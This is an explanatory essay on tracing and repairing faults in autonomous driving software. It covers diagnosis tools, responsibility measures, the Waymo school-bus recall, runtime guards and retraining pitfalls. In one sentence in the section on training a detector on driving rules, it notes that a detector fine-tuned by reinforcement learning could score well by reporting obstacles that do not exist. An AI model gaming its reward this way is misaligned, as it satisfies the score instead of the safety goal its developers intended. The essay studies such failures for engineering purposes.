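These four roles come from *Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), which presents a diagnosis tool called HINT. The localisation jump came first, but correcting it would leave the gap at 0.4 metres. The hard braking is the most obvious abnormality, but removing it would probably make the pass more dangerous.

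An old Apollo bug shows how a fault in one component can surface in another. A car failed to overtake a nearly stationary vehicle although there was plenty of room. A faulty filter in the prediction component had discarded valid forecasts for nearby vehicles, so the system chose a wrong forecast in which the vehicle ahead got in the way. The planner's decision to wait was sensible given that forecast.

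Sometimes the cause of a violation produces no abnormal output. In *Interventional Root Cause Analysis of Failures in Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception Systems*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues describe an Autoware car that got stuck in front of an uphill ramp. The planner was mistakenly receiving the raw lidar points as well as the finished object list, and it treated the slope in the raw points as an obstacle. The object recognition modules were not at fault. This comes close to an interaction failure in the strict sense, because the fault was in the connection between the components.

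### Diagnosis from the recording alone

ACAV, the tool built by Sun and colleagues, needs only a recording. It first discards the parts unrelated to the accident, removing 62 percent of the frames while keeping 94 percent of the critical ones. It then plots the car's planned distance along its path against time and adds a block wherever another road user occupies that path. It draws these blocks twice, once from the car's forecasts and once from where the road users actually went.

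Suppose a car travelling at 10 m/s forecasts that another vehicle will cross its path 30 metres ahead between seconds 5 and 6, but the vehicle crosses between seconds 3 and 4. The plan puts the car at that point at second 3, which avoids the forecast crossing but not the actual one, so ACAV reports a wrong forecast. If the plan had put the car there during the forecast crossing, ACAV would report a planning error. If the plan avoided both crossings and the car still crashed, ACAV checks whether the car failed to follow its plan.

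ACAV found at least one causal event in 103 of 110 simulated accidents, and 264 events in all. "Vehicle out of control" was among the causes in all 103 because every accident took place in rain or snow, so it is little help to engineers deciding what to repair. ACAV's list of causes also has no entry for perception errors, so it can't attribute an accident to a missed detection.

HINT also works without rerunning anything. It uses language models to generate hypotheses from the recording and a bird's-eye view of the scene, and scripts to check each hypothesis against the recorded messages. It then assigns the abnormal outputs to the four roles above and compares the suspected component's documentation with its code to find the fault. On nine real Apollo bugs, HINT identified the right component in eight. For seven of them, it also listed the faulty class, a unit of code, among its top five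 candidates. Without the description of the scene, it identified the right component in only three. With only nine cases, eight successes are compatible with a true success rate as low as 52 percent.

*From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues, 2026) tests a similar approach on driverless mining trucks from Volvo Autonomous Solutions. Each investigation starts with one recording and a short ticket. The ticket's timestamp may be several minutes late, and its text may include the reporter's theory of the cause. The system shows this theory to only one language-model analyst, so that it doesn't influence the four others, which examine the same evidence using different methods. An explanation ranks higher if several analysts reach it independently.

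The system named the faulty file in one of its top three explanations in 10 of 12 past incidents. A single agent with the same model and tools did so in 8, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The median cost per incident was $8.69 for the system and $0.94 for the single agent.

Two engineers who knew the actual fix also judged the explanations. One engineer accepted at least one of the top three explanations in nine incidents, and the other did so in four. In three incidents, the system identified code that the fix had changed, but neither engineer accepted its explanation. Finding the right file is therefore not enough to show that a diagnosis is correct.

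### Diagnosis by rerunning with one thing changed

A tool that reruns the violation can directly test a hypothesis about its cause. *ROCAS* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of LAV, an open-source driving system that suddenly stopped in a roundabout. One of LAV's networks estimates the probability that the car needs to brake, and the car brakes if the estimate exceeds 0.1. A red truck ahead looked enough like a red traffic light to raise the estimate to about 0.2.

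ROCAS first changes the car's surroundings to find what triggered the accident. When it removed the truck, the car drove on, so the truck was the trigger. It then compares the messages in the two runs to find the component whose outputs diverged first. Finally, it changes that component's settings until the accident no longer happens, while keeping the car's earlier path almost the same to rule out solutions in which the car never moves. In the roundabout, raising the braking threshold to 0.5 prevented the accident.

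Narrowing the search to one component makes the method practical. Apollo has 1,114 settings, 222 of them in the planner, and a search through all of them found nothing in 12 hours. Feng and colleagues tested ROCAS on 144 accidents of 12 types and found a responsible setting for 10 types. The other two types involved missing features, such as a way to avoid a collision from the side. ROCAS can't trace a violation to its cause if preventing it requires changes to two components, and it can only identify causes that it can change. For example, correcting the braking network's estimate would also have kept LAV moving, but ROCAS doesn't retrain networks.

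Wan and colleagues' tool, DVCA ("driving violation cause analysis"), replaces a component's outputs with perfect ones taken from the simulator. To replace the controller, it moves the car exactly along the planned path. There is no perfect planner to substitute, so DVCA makes every other component perfect and attributes the violation to the planner if it still occurs. This rule would also attribute an unavoidable collision to the planner.

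If the violation disappears, DVCA corrects perception, prediction, control and localisation one at a time, in that order, and identifies the first component whose correction prevents the violation. It then searches for the last moment at which correcting that component would still have prevented it. Each rerun halves the search range, so 600 possible moments take about ten reruns.

The order in which a method tests components can determine which one it identifies as the cause. Wan and colleagues use the Tempe crash as their motivating example. Steadily recognizing the pedestrian would probably have prevented that crash, and so would correctly forecasting her path. In such a case, DVCA would identify perception as the cause only because it tests perception first.

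IRCA, the tool from Wang and colleagues, searches for faulty modules within the perception system, where several detectors feed into shared fusion steps. At each fusion step, it corrects one incoming branch and checks whether the result improves. If so, IRCA drops the other branches and splits the remaining chain in half to narrow the search. This took about three interventions and less than five minutes per case on real faults. On Autoware faults reported by other developers, IRCA had an F1 score of 95.4 percent.

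### Two repairs that each work

In one of those reported faults, Autoware failed to detect a cyclist close to a car. Two programs were processing the same lidar data. The neural network missed the cyclist because her points overlapped with the car's, and the clustering program merged the two into a single object. Suppose that the vehicle then passed her too closely, and that it would have left enough room if either program had reported her:

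| Neural network | Clustering program | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Yes |
| Corrected | Wrong | No |
| Wrong | Corrected | No |
| Corrected | Corrected | No |

As with the car that stopped too close to the van, an engineer who corrects only one of the two errors will blame that one. But the violation required both errors, so there is no single responsible component for further reruns to identify.

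A real test car had a similar failure when it missed a pedestrian standing beside a stationary Nissan 13 metres ahead. After IRCA corrected the clustering program, the system detected the pedestrian, and IRCA identified only that program as the cause. IRCA's main score counts such an answer as fully correct because it compares each answer with the valid explanation that matches it best. When Wang and colleagues instead required answers to include every module from every valid explanation, the F1 score for this type of perception system fell from 90 to 67 percent.

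They also write that they found no "collaborative" faults, in which several errors must combine to cause a failure. That may be true within a single branch, but the missed cyclist required an error in both branches, so it fits their definition.

### Dividing responsibility

One response is to give each component a share of the responsibility. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to do this in 1953, for dividing the gains of a group among its members. Let *v*(*S*) be 1 if correcting the set of components *S* removes the violation, and 0 if it doesn't. With *n* components in the set *N*, the share of component *i* is

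$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big)$$

This is the difference that correcting component *i* makes, averaged over every order in which engineers could correct the components. In the cyclist case there are two orders, since they could correct either the network or the clustering program first. In both orders, the first correction removes the violation and the second changes nothing, so each component's share is one half.

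Now suppose there is no clustering program, and a filter after the network wrongly discards small objects, as one in Autoware did with traffic cones. Correcting only one component doesn't help, because either the network still fails to report the cyclist or the filter still discards her. Whichever component the engineers correct second gets the credit, so the shares are again one half each. Shapley values therefore can't distinguish this case, where the team needs both repairs, from the previous one, where it needed only one.

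In 2004, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a measure that gives a component a responsibility of 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other corrections needed before correcting this component determines whether the violation occurs. Two components each score 1 if repairing either one is enough to prevent the violation, and one half if both need repair. The drawback is that these scores don't add up to a fixed total.

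Shares also depend on how engineers divide the system into components. Suppose the network, the filter and the clustering program are all wrong, and the team can remove the violation by correcting either the clustering program alone or both of the others. The clustering program completes the repair in four of the six possible orders of correcting the three components, so its share is two thirds, and the other two get one sixth each. If the team counts the same network and filter as one component, the clustering program's share drops to one half.

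Shapley's formula follows from four assumptions: the shares add up to the whole effect, components that make the same difference get the same share, a component that never makes a difference gets nothing, and a component's share of several violations added together is the sum of its shares of each. These assumptions are reasonable for accounting, but they leave out the cost of each repair and who was responsible for preventing the problem.

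Engineers also have to decide what "correcting" a component means. In an Apollo case from the IRCA study, correcting the camera detector didn't restore a missed pedestrian, because the fusion module didn't use the detector's output. Replacing the fusion module's output with the true objects would always work, because it hides every earlier perception error. A fairer correction would replace it with the best output possible from the inputs the module received, but that output is much harder to determine.

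The calculation also requires a result for every combination of corrections, which means 32 combinations for five components and 1,024 for ten. At five minutes per run, ten components would take about 85 hours. Engineers can instead estimate the shares from a random sample of the orders in which components are corrected. None of the diagnosis tools described here calculates these shares.

### How the benchmarks were built

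The tools' success rates depend heavily on which failures their developers chose to test:

| Tool | Reruns the violation | Test cases | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAV | No | 1,206 accidents, one type of injected fault at a time | 96% correct for prediction faults, 86% for planning faults |
| ROCAS | Yes | 144 accidents from earlier studies | Setting found for 10 of 12 types |
| DVCA | Yes | 8 real bugs, plus single injected faults | Right component every time |
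| IRCA | Yes | Real perception faults, plus one or two injected faults | F1 of 95% for real faults, 97% for single and 89% for double |
| HINT | No | 9 real bugs, plus 63 injected faults | Right component for 8 of 9 real bugs |
| Volvo workflow | No | 12 past incidents | Right file in 10 |

The fault-injection tests of ACAV, DVCA and HINT put faults in one component at a time, so high accuracy on them doesn't show that a tool can recognise a failure caused by components interacting. DVCA also got all eight real bugs right, but seven of them were in the planner, so a program that always answered "planner" would have scored 88 percent.

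Wan and colleagues state that their tool assumes one main faulty component, as do Zheng and colleagues. Wan and colleagues defend the assumption with figures from Waymo, whose cars could drive up to 18,000 miles without a disengagement. From these figures, they estimate that the chance of triggering a given bug within a mile is less than 1 in 18,000, and that the chance of two independent bugs causing the same violation is about the square of that. The argument doesn't cover errors with a shared cause, such as low sun that affects two detectors at once, or violations in which every component works as designed.

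IRCA's tests with two injected faults are harder. DVCA found only 43 percent of the faulty modules in them because it stops after the first one, while IRCA found 90 percent. But IRCA assumes that each fault on a path is enough to cause the failure by itself, so these tests measure how well a tool finds several component failures at once. Wang and colleagues left the ramp case out of their scores because its cause lay outside the perception system.

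Real bugs pose a different problem, because a tool's answer usually counts as right only if it names what the developers changed. In one of the Volvo incidents, a truck stopped at the edge of a ramp, and in some repeated runs it drove onto the edge. The truck had briefly exceeded a reduced speed limit, which switched off the search for terrain too dangerous to drive on. The person who reported the incident blamed the speed control, but the developers changed the switch so that briefly speeding would no longer turn the search off. Better speed control might also have kept the search running, yet a tool that blamed speed control would have been marked wrong.

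A benchmark for interaction failures could use pairs of errors that are harmless separately but cause a violation together. Its developers would confirm each pair with four runs, as in the cyclist table, and give a tool full credit only if it identified both errors.

### Bugs in open-source driving and robot software

Seegers and colleagues summarise two studies of real bugs that give some idea of how often failures involve several components. Garcia and colleagues sorted 499 bugs from Apollo and Autoware, in components ranging from perception to control, into 13 root causes. Timperley and colleagues examined 221 bugs in seven systems built on ROS, a widely used framework for passing messages between robot programs. They found that failures often span several communicating components even when the fix changes only one file.

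Counting fixes won't show what percentage of bugs are mismatches between components, because a developer can usually repair a mismatch by changing the component on one side, and the fix is then recorded as a bug in that component. Other research cited by Zheng and colleagues identifies planning as the main source of failures in Apollo and Autoware, but some of those planning bugs may be mismatches that developers found easiest to fix in the planner.

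Public records also yield few reproducible cases. Wan and colleagues started with 9,711 merged code changes and could reconstruct only six as driving violations. Most changes were unrelated to driving behaviour, and the descriptions of the rest rarely explained how to trigger the bug.

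## Repairing one component without causing another violation

After tracing a violation to one component, a team will usually change that component and release new software. But engineers tuned the rest of the system around the old version, often without recording which of its properties they relied on. Waymo's school-bus recall of December 2025 is the best public example of a change in one part of a system that caused violations through another part.

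### An old feature and a new predictor

Drivers in the US must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, and stay stopped until the signal ends. According to Waymo's recall report to NHTSA, the company's software had features that kept the car from blocking "priority vehicles", such as public buses and school buses. If the software determined that the car was in the way of one, it moved the car.

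On 20 August 2025, a new release of Waymo's driving software changed how it predicted what other road users intend to do. Waymo had deployed the release broadly by mid-September. From then on, the software sometimes classified a Waymo car waiting for a school bus as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on while the bus's stop arm was still out.

In the first known case, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then continued. NHTSA opened an investigation in October after a report from Atlanta that a driverless Waymo car had driven past the whole left side of a stopped bus while students were getting off. This may have been the 22 September event. Waymo's engineers noticed in October that its cars were passing school buses more often, and traced the increase to this behaviour. The company sent a fix to all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and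 17 November. It knew of 12 traffic citations for the behaviour, the last on 14 November, and no collisions.

Waymo says its fix stops the software from ranking "get out of the way" above "stay stopped for the school bus". The recall report doesn't mention any change to the prediction method, so Waymo seems to have repaired the component that received the new predictions, not the one that made them. That was probably the safer choice, because under the old ranking, a later change to the predictions could have caused another violation.

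The report also doesn't say whether the new predictions were wrong. The software may have wrongly predicted that a stationary bus was about to pull out, which would be a component error. Or the new method may have been more accurate overall, and the old one may have kept the feature from triggering only by luck. Either way, the violations occurred only because the old feature was combined with the new predictions.

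Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025, but that was before the August release, so none of those miles tested this combination. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman argues more generally that a safe record on earlier software does not predict new behaviour.

### Violations after the fix

On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car passed a school bus in Austin, Texas. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car was coming the other way and was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus during the same stop.

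This account does not involve the feature that keeps cars from blocking buses. The remote assistant was in effect another component, and its one-word output released a car that had stopped correctly. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. It would need to find out what the assistant could see and whether the software was itself detecting flashing lights when it accepted the answer. If it was, the violation would have been prevented by a rule that a remote "no" can't release the car while its own sensors still detect a stop arm, though cars would then sometimes wait a long time behind buses with faulty signals.

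On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into whether the 2025 fix was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles, that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, and that NHTSA will also investigate what caused those later incidents.

The fix may have reduced the rate of incidents even though most of them came after it. The faulty combination was on the road for about two months before the fix, and the following year included about nine months of school. If cars passed 10 buses a month before the fix and 3 a month afterwards, 27 of the 47 incidents would come after it, although the rate had fallen by 70 percent. Outsiders can't do this calculation with real numbers because NHTSA's filing marks the total as confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo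 School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out.

Waymo says it has received no citations since March, but citations are a poor measure of violations because they depend on someone recording the car. Koopman notes that most reports come from Austin because its school buses carry enforcement cameras.

A gradual rollout also makes it harder to tell whether a repair worked. In a letter quoted in Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, Austin's school district complained that five violations happened after Waymo's 5 November assurance that updates were in place. But the rollout continued until 17 November, so some of those cars may still have had the old software.

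The later incidents could have several causes. The original behaviour may survive in situations the fix doesn't cover, or remote assistants may have made more mistakes like the one in January. The November release also contained other changes to behaviour around school buses, and these may have introduced a new fault. Until the investigators report, there is no good reason to assume one cause explains all the incidents.

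### Entanglement

Components are entangled when changing one alters how well another works. Entanglement often begins with two errors that cancel out. Suppose a detector places cyclists 0.4 metres nearer to the car than they are. The team tunes the planner in closed-loop tests and settles on a margin of 1.2 metres, which gives cyclists 1.6 metres of actual clearance. When someone later corrects the detector, results improve on every offline test, but the car now passes cyclists at 1.2 metres, which violates the 1.5-metre requirement.

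*On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2017) measured entanglement in an image captioning system with three learned components. A visual detector lists words for what is in the image, each with a score. A language model then writes up to 500 likely captions from those words, without access to the image, and a reranker picks the caption that fits the image best.

Building a better version of each component would have taken months, so they paid online workers to correct the components' outputs by hand. For 1,000 images, workers corrected the detector's word list, removed captions that were ungrammatical or made no sense, or chose the best of the reranker's top ten. The system then continued from the corrected output, and other workers judged the final caption. The complete set of repairs cost $1,850.

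| Repaired by hand | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.8% |
| Detector, objects only | 69.1% |
| Detector, activities only | 57.1% |
| Detector, objects and activities | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three components | 86.9% |

Repairing the reranker helped more than repairing the detector, which the system's designers had expected to matter most. Correcting the activities, such as "holding" or "riding", made the captions slightly worse. The drop of seven images in a thousand could be chance, but adding the activity repairs to the object repairs also lowered the result, from 69.1 to 68.0 percent.

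Correcting a component's input can make its output worse. In one image, a teddy bear was wearing glasses, and the detector had wrongly listed a computer. When workers removed "computer" from the list, the caption got worse. The language model assigned a low probability to a teddy bear with glasses, so it wrote about a person instead, a larger mistake that the wrong word had prevented.

On average, the three components interacted less than these examples suggest. The separate repairs gained 10.2, 1.5 and 15.8 percentage points, a total of 27.5, and all three together gained 29.1. Each repair therefore kept most of its benefit regardless of what the other components did. This is reassuring for a captioning system, where average performance matters most, but less so for a car, where one bad combination in a thousand may cause a collision.

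### Improvements that make the next model worse

Retraining the language model on the corrected word lists might not have been enough. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) show in *Fixes That Fail* that a change can make one model better on its own test but leave a later model worse on its test, even after the team has retrained the later model on the new outputs. They call such a change a "self-defeating improvement".

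To explain how this can happen, they split the later model's error into three parts. Let *v* be the earlier model and *w* the later one, with ℓ the later model's test error. Then

$$\ell(w \circ v) - \ell(w^*) = \underbrace{\ell(w^{\dagger} \circ v) - \ell(w^*)}_{\text{upstream}} + \underbrace{\ell(w^{\dagger}_{H} \circ v) - \ell(w^{\dagger} \circ v)}_{\text{approximation}} + \underbrace{\ell(w \circ v) - \ell(w^{\dagger}_{H} \circ v)}_{\text{estimation}}$$

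where each term is an average over the data. Here *w*\* is the best possible system, *w*<sup>†</sup> is the best possible later model given the outputs of *v*, and *w*<sup>†</sup><sub>H</sub> is the best one of the type the team uses, such as a straight-line classifier.

The upstream part comes from information that *v* has lost. The approximation part arises when the later model is too simple to use the outputs it gets. For instance, more accurate outputs may separate two classes along a curve, where the old ones happened to separate them along a straight line. The estimation part arises when the right model is available but there is too little training data to find it.

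Improving one of two models that feed a later model can also make their errors too alike. Wu and colleagues illustrate this with abstract shapes, but the same problem can arise in sensor fusion. Suppose a camera network misses 10 percent of cyclists, all in low sun, and a lidar network misses 5 percent, all beside parked cars. The two never miss the same cyclist and never raise a false alarm, so a fusion model that accepts a report from either finds every cyclist. The team then installs a better camera network that detects cyclists in low sun but misses the same 5 percent beside parked cars as the lidar network. The camera network now finds 95 percent of cyclists instead of 90, but the fusion model finds 95 percent instead of 100. Retraining the fusion model can't help, because its inputs for the missed cyclists are the same as for an empty road.

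They then looked for the effect in a realistic system that detects cars and pedestrians using a pair of cameras. A first network estimates disparity, the sideways shift of each point between the left and right images. Distance is a constant divided by disparity, so the same disparity error causes a larger distance error for farther objects. If the constant is 400, a disparity of 40 pixels means a distance of 10 metres, and 10 pixels means 40 metres. A one-pixel error changes the first distance by about 0.25 metres and the second by about 3.6 metres. Detection networks then look for cars and pedestrians in the resulting point cloud.

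The original disparity network had learned to reduce its error in metres, which puts the emphasis on distant points. The replacement learned to reduce its error in pixels. Its average error fell from 1.28 to 1.21, so on the standard test it was an improvement. Within 20 metres, the error fell from 1.32 to about 1.2, but farther away it rose from about 1.1 to about 1.2. They retrained two kinds of detector on each network's outputs, with these average precision scores for three-dimensional boxes:

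| Retrained detector | Original disparity network | Improved disparity network |
|---|---|---|
| Cars, Point-RCNN | 39.9 | 38.8 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.6 | 32.8 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 34.4 | 27.6 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 43.0 | 43.1 |

The losses for cars are small and may be partly due to chance in training. Wu and colleagues attribute them to the upstream part, since most cars in the data are far away, where the new network is worse. The seven-point loss for pedestrians is harder to attribute to chance. It is also more surprising, because the test counted only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the new network is better.

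Their explanation is that the detector had trained on pedestrians at all distances, and the distant ones had become noisier. When they trained it only on pedestrians within 20 metres, Point-RCNN's score with the improved network rose from 30.5 to 34.2 and Frustum PointNet's from 44.1 to 46.1, which confirms the explanation. The fix was only partial, however, since Point-RCNN's score was still no better than its original 34.4.

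### What retraining cures

Retraining works well when the later component has only adapted to the old outputs, like the planner with its margin of 1.2 metres. If the problem is in the estimation part, the team also needs more or better-chosen training data, and if it is in the approximation part, a more capable model. None of these changes restores information that the earlier component no longer passes on. To restore it, the team has to change what the earlier component learns to do, for example by giving more weight to errors on distant points.

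Training all the components together would in principle solve this problem. Wu and colleagues list practical obstacles: a supplier may own one of the models, some models must be updated every few hours and others every few months, and one model may feed hundreds of others with conflicting requirements. They suggest narrowing the interface instead, though they did not test this. If a classifier's stated probabilities always match how often it is right, replacing it disrupts the later models less.

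Retraining the later component also changes its output, which gives new inputs to any component that receives it. Retraining reduces the later component's average error, but tests of steering networks by Ul Haq and colleagues showed that average error is a weak guide to whether a car will break a safety requirement. Retraining doesn't update hand-written rules, such as a ranking between two behaviours, so someone has to remember to review them.

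### A simple layer that overrides a learned one

A team can also leave the faulty component unchanged and add a runtime guard, a separate mechanism that checks or overrides the main system while it operates. The best-known design is Simplex, which Lui Sha introduced for control systems. A complex, high-performance controller normally controls the system, and a simple one that engineers can fully verify takes over when the system approaches an unsafe state.

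A verified controller that could drive a whole city route would be as complicated as the system it protects. *Synergistic Redundancy* (Bansal, Yu and colleagues, 2022) therefore limits the verified controller to detecting obstacles and stopping. It also separates detecting an object from classifying it, which detection networks usually do together. Only detection is essential for avoiding a collision, and in the Tempe crash classification interfered with it.

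Their guard uses a conventional algorithm that groups nearby lidar points. Its developers can calculate which objects it is certain to find. At a distance *x*, an object must have a height *y* of at least

$$y \ge kx + b$$

where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the settings. This gives a maximum safe speed. Suppose *k* is 0.02 and *b* is 0.2 metres. The guard is then sure to find an object 0.8 metres tall from 30 metres away. With a response time of half a second and braking of 6 m/s², a car can stop in that distance from about 16 m/s. If the guard must also stop for objects half a metre tall, which it is sure to find only from 15 metres, the limit drops to 10.7 m/s.

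*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) addresses the main complaint about such guards, that they stop too often, by letting the guard and the learned system exchange information. If the learned planner proposes an unsafe action, the guard first sends it the obstacle's position and requests another plan, and brakes only if the new plan is also unsafe. The guard also uses the learned system's lane detection. It brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, only releases the throttle for one in the next lane, and ignores the rest.

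They tested the lane information in CARLA with a learned driver, TransFuser++. To imitate a missed detection, they recorded its commands on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present. Each setting had ten runs:

| | Learned driver alone | Guard without lane information | Guard with lane information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle in the car's lane: runs with a collision | 10 | 0 | 0 |
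| Obstacle in the car's lane: routes completed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Obstacle beside the lane: runs with a collision | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Obstacle beside the lane: routes completed | 10 | 1 | 7 |

The guard prevented every collision. Without lane information, it also stopped the car in nine of ten runs for an obstacle that posed no danger. With lane information, it did so in only three, and the completed runs took about 15 seconds instead of 10.5. No guarded car got past an obstacle in its own lane, partly because each run ended when the car came to a full stop. TransFuser++ can't accept a request for a new plan, so Bansal and colleagues tested the replanning half of the design with a different planner, which found a way around in 29 of 39 runs.

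The guarantee assumes working sensors, correct lane detection and obstacles that stand still or move away, so it covers less than the zero in the table might suggest. It does not cover a cyclist who swerves into the lane, or a school bus with its stop arm out, which may be in another lane and block nothing. Detecting a flashing red light requires a learned classifier, and adding one means the guard is no longer the simple, verified layer that justified the design.

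### Shared blind spots

A guard is less useful the more it shares with the main system. For example, two copies of the same detector will miss the same cyclist. Bansal and colleagues conclude that a guard may use the learned system's outputs, but not anything that the guarded component also depends on. If an obstacle detector and its guard share a preprocessing step, one fault there can make both miss an obstacle.

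Lane detection passes this test, by their definition, because it doesn't feed the obstacle detector and the obstacle detector doesn't feed it. But the definition allows the two to share a source. Low sun can spoil a camera image for both, and a single network may compute both from the same internal features. Suppose a lane fault alone makes the car unsafe 30 percent of the time, a missed obstacle does so 80 percent of the time, and a lane fault disables the guard half the time. If both faults occur at once, their formulas give these chances of unsafe behaviour:

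| Design | Chance |
|---|---|
| No guard | 86% |
| Guard that ignores lane information | 30% |
| Guard that uses lane information | 58% |

They exclude double faults from both guards' guarantees and accept the extra risk to reduce needless stops. This is reasonable if double faults are rare. Double faults might not be rare, mainly because lane and obstacle errors can have a common cause.

### Correcting the estimate before the controller uses it

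*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* places the safeguard earlier, between perception and the controller. The controller still determines the vehicle's actions, but it receives a corrected input. A second network learns from recorded driving which true states could have produced each perception output, and the correction always passes the riskiest of them to the controller. For example, if perception estimates that the vehicle ahead is 30 metres away, and in fog that output has occurred at true distances from 24 to 33 metres, the controller receives 24.

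*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* tests this on cruise control with lane keeping in CARLA, in 54 scenarios that combine three roads, six kinds of weather and three steering controllers. With perfect perception, the car was safe in every scenario. With learned perception, it left its lane or hit the vehicle ahead in all 45 scenarios with fog or rain and in no others. The correction made 33 of those 45 scenarios (73 percent) safe and lengthened the drives by 2.8 percent on average.

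The paper attributes the other 12 to the correction network, whose range of plausible states sometimes left out the true state. On new data, the range included the true state 91.2 percent of the time. If the misses were independent, the range would include the true state at ten steps in a row only 40 percent of the time. The paper's proof of safety requires the range to include the true state at every step, so it rarely applies to a whole drive.

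The correction rescued all 15 unsafe scenarios with one steering controller, 12 of 15 with another and only 6 of 15 with the third, although perception, roads and weather were the same each time. How well the repair to perception worked therefore depended on the controller, which the repair did not modify. This is another example of entanglement.

The method also requires ranking states by risk so that any action that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one. Distance to the vehicle ahead gives such a ranking, as long as no vehicle is close behind. It is doubtful that position in the lane does, because the steering that keeps a car at the right-hand edge in its lane would push a car at the left-hand edge out of it.

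### Training a detector on the vehicle's own rules

A third kind of repair is to train perception on the whole vehicle's behaviour. Fan and colleagues did this with the four driving rules described earlier. They took a detector already trained on labelled images and fine-tuned it by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different outputs and learns from a score.

The detector gives each possible box a probability. In training, the program draws boxes at random according to these probabilities, passes them to the controller, and lets the simulator run. At the end it converts the rule violations into a reward *R*, and adjusts the detector's parameters *θ* in the direction

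$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \nabla_{\theta} \log \pi_{\theta}(a_t \mid s_t)\, R\right]$$

where *s*<sub>t</sub> is the image at time *t*, *a*<sub>t</sub> the boxes drawn for it, and *π*<sub>θ</sub> the probability of those boxes. If runs that include the box around a cyclist score better than runs that leave it out, that box becomes more probable. Missing a car parked far down a side street changes nothing in the run, so it has little effect on training.

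The calculation doesn't require access to the internals of the controller or the simulator, so the method works with conventional control software. Fan and colleagues report that the simulated vehicle was safer with the fine-tuned detectors than with the originals. Without the rule against needless braking, a detector could score well by reporting obstacles that don't exist.

The drawback is that the detector becomes fitted to one controller. If that controller brakes late, training may teach the detector to place boxes slightly too near, and a later repair to the controller would then make the car brake too early. Teams that train this way have to treat the detector and controller as one component when they release new software.

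### New interactions between guard and main system

A guard is another component with its own interfaces, and Uber switched off the Volvo's factory braking because of conflicts at those interfaces. The correction network depends on one particular detector, whose errors it has learned, so its ranges may be wrong after an update to that detector. The car would then lose protection when its perception was least familiar.

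A guard that brakes also changes what the main system senses next. A learned planner that rarely stopped in the middle of a lane during training may respond badly after the guard stops it there. Drivers behind may not expect the stop. In the near-lane test by Bansal and colleagues, the road was empty, so nine needless stops in ten runs only delayed the car. On a busy street, some of these stops would violate the requirement not to brake hard on a clear road.

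Finally, a guard can hide a fault. If it catches every mistake a new detector makes, the closed-loop results look as good as before, even though the car now depends on a mechanism that engineers meant for emergencies. Testers can detect this by counting how often the guard intervenes.

Until a company knows that a repair works, it can also keep its cars out of situations where the violation occurs. Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop operating during school-bus hours, but according to Koopman, Waymo declined.

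### Checks after a change to a component

The cases above suggest an order for the checks, from cheap to expensive:

1. Run the old and new versions on the same recordings and list every case that the old one got right and the new one gets wrong. A detector that now misses 3 cyclists in 100 instead of 5 may still miss 2 that its predecessor found.
2. List everything that receives the component's output, including old rules that rarely trigger, and count how often each triggers with the old outputs and the new. A count of how often the software told a waiting car to move off might have exposed the school-bus problem before the August release, if the recordings included enough school buses.
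3. Rerun past violations and near misses in closed loop with only this component changed.
4. If a later component needs retraining, test all four combinations of old and new versions, then repeat the first three checks for the retrained component.
5. Run the tests with the guard on and off, and compare how often it intervenes before and after the change.
6. Release the software to a small part of the fleet first, and count violations per encounter with the situation in question, not per mile. If a car wrongly passes one school bus in 500, the team needs about 1,500 encounters for a 95 percent chance of seeing it happen even once.

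## End-to-end networks and systems built on language models

Engineers hand-wrote most of the interfaces described so far, including Openpilot's fusion rule and the Waymo feature that moved cars out of the way of buses. A team can instead train the whole chain as one network, which leaves fewer places where two developers can misunderstand each other. Robots and software agents built on language models still have separate components, which often exchange ordinary sentences. These can carry more information than a list of boxes but have no fixed meaning.

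### Driving networks trained as one piece

An end-to-end driving network turns sensor data directly into a path or a steering command. Kapse traces the idea to ALVINN, a network with 29 hidden units that steered a vehicle in 1989 using a 30-by-32-pixel camera image and data from a laser range finder. Modern versions learn by imitating human drivers, by trial and error in simulation, or both.

Joint training uses the error in the final path to adjust every stage of the network, so the early stages learn to pass on whatever helps the later ones. Developers don't have to specify whether a cyclist's position means the centre of the bicycle or its nearest edge. They also retrain the detector and planner together, so they can't correct the detector's errors while leaving in place a planner that had adapted to them.

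End-to-end networks often keep the separate stages. UniAD, a widely used example, has separate parts for tracking, motion prediction and planning. The map, runtime guards and remote staff around the network also remain. The remote assistant whose "No" released a stopped Waymo car in Austin could have released a car with an end-to-end network just as easily.

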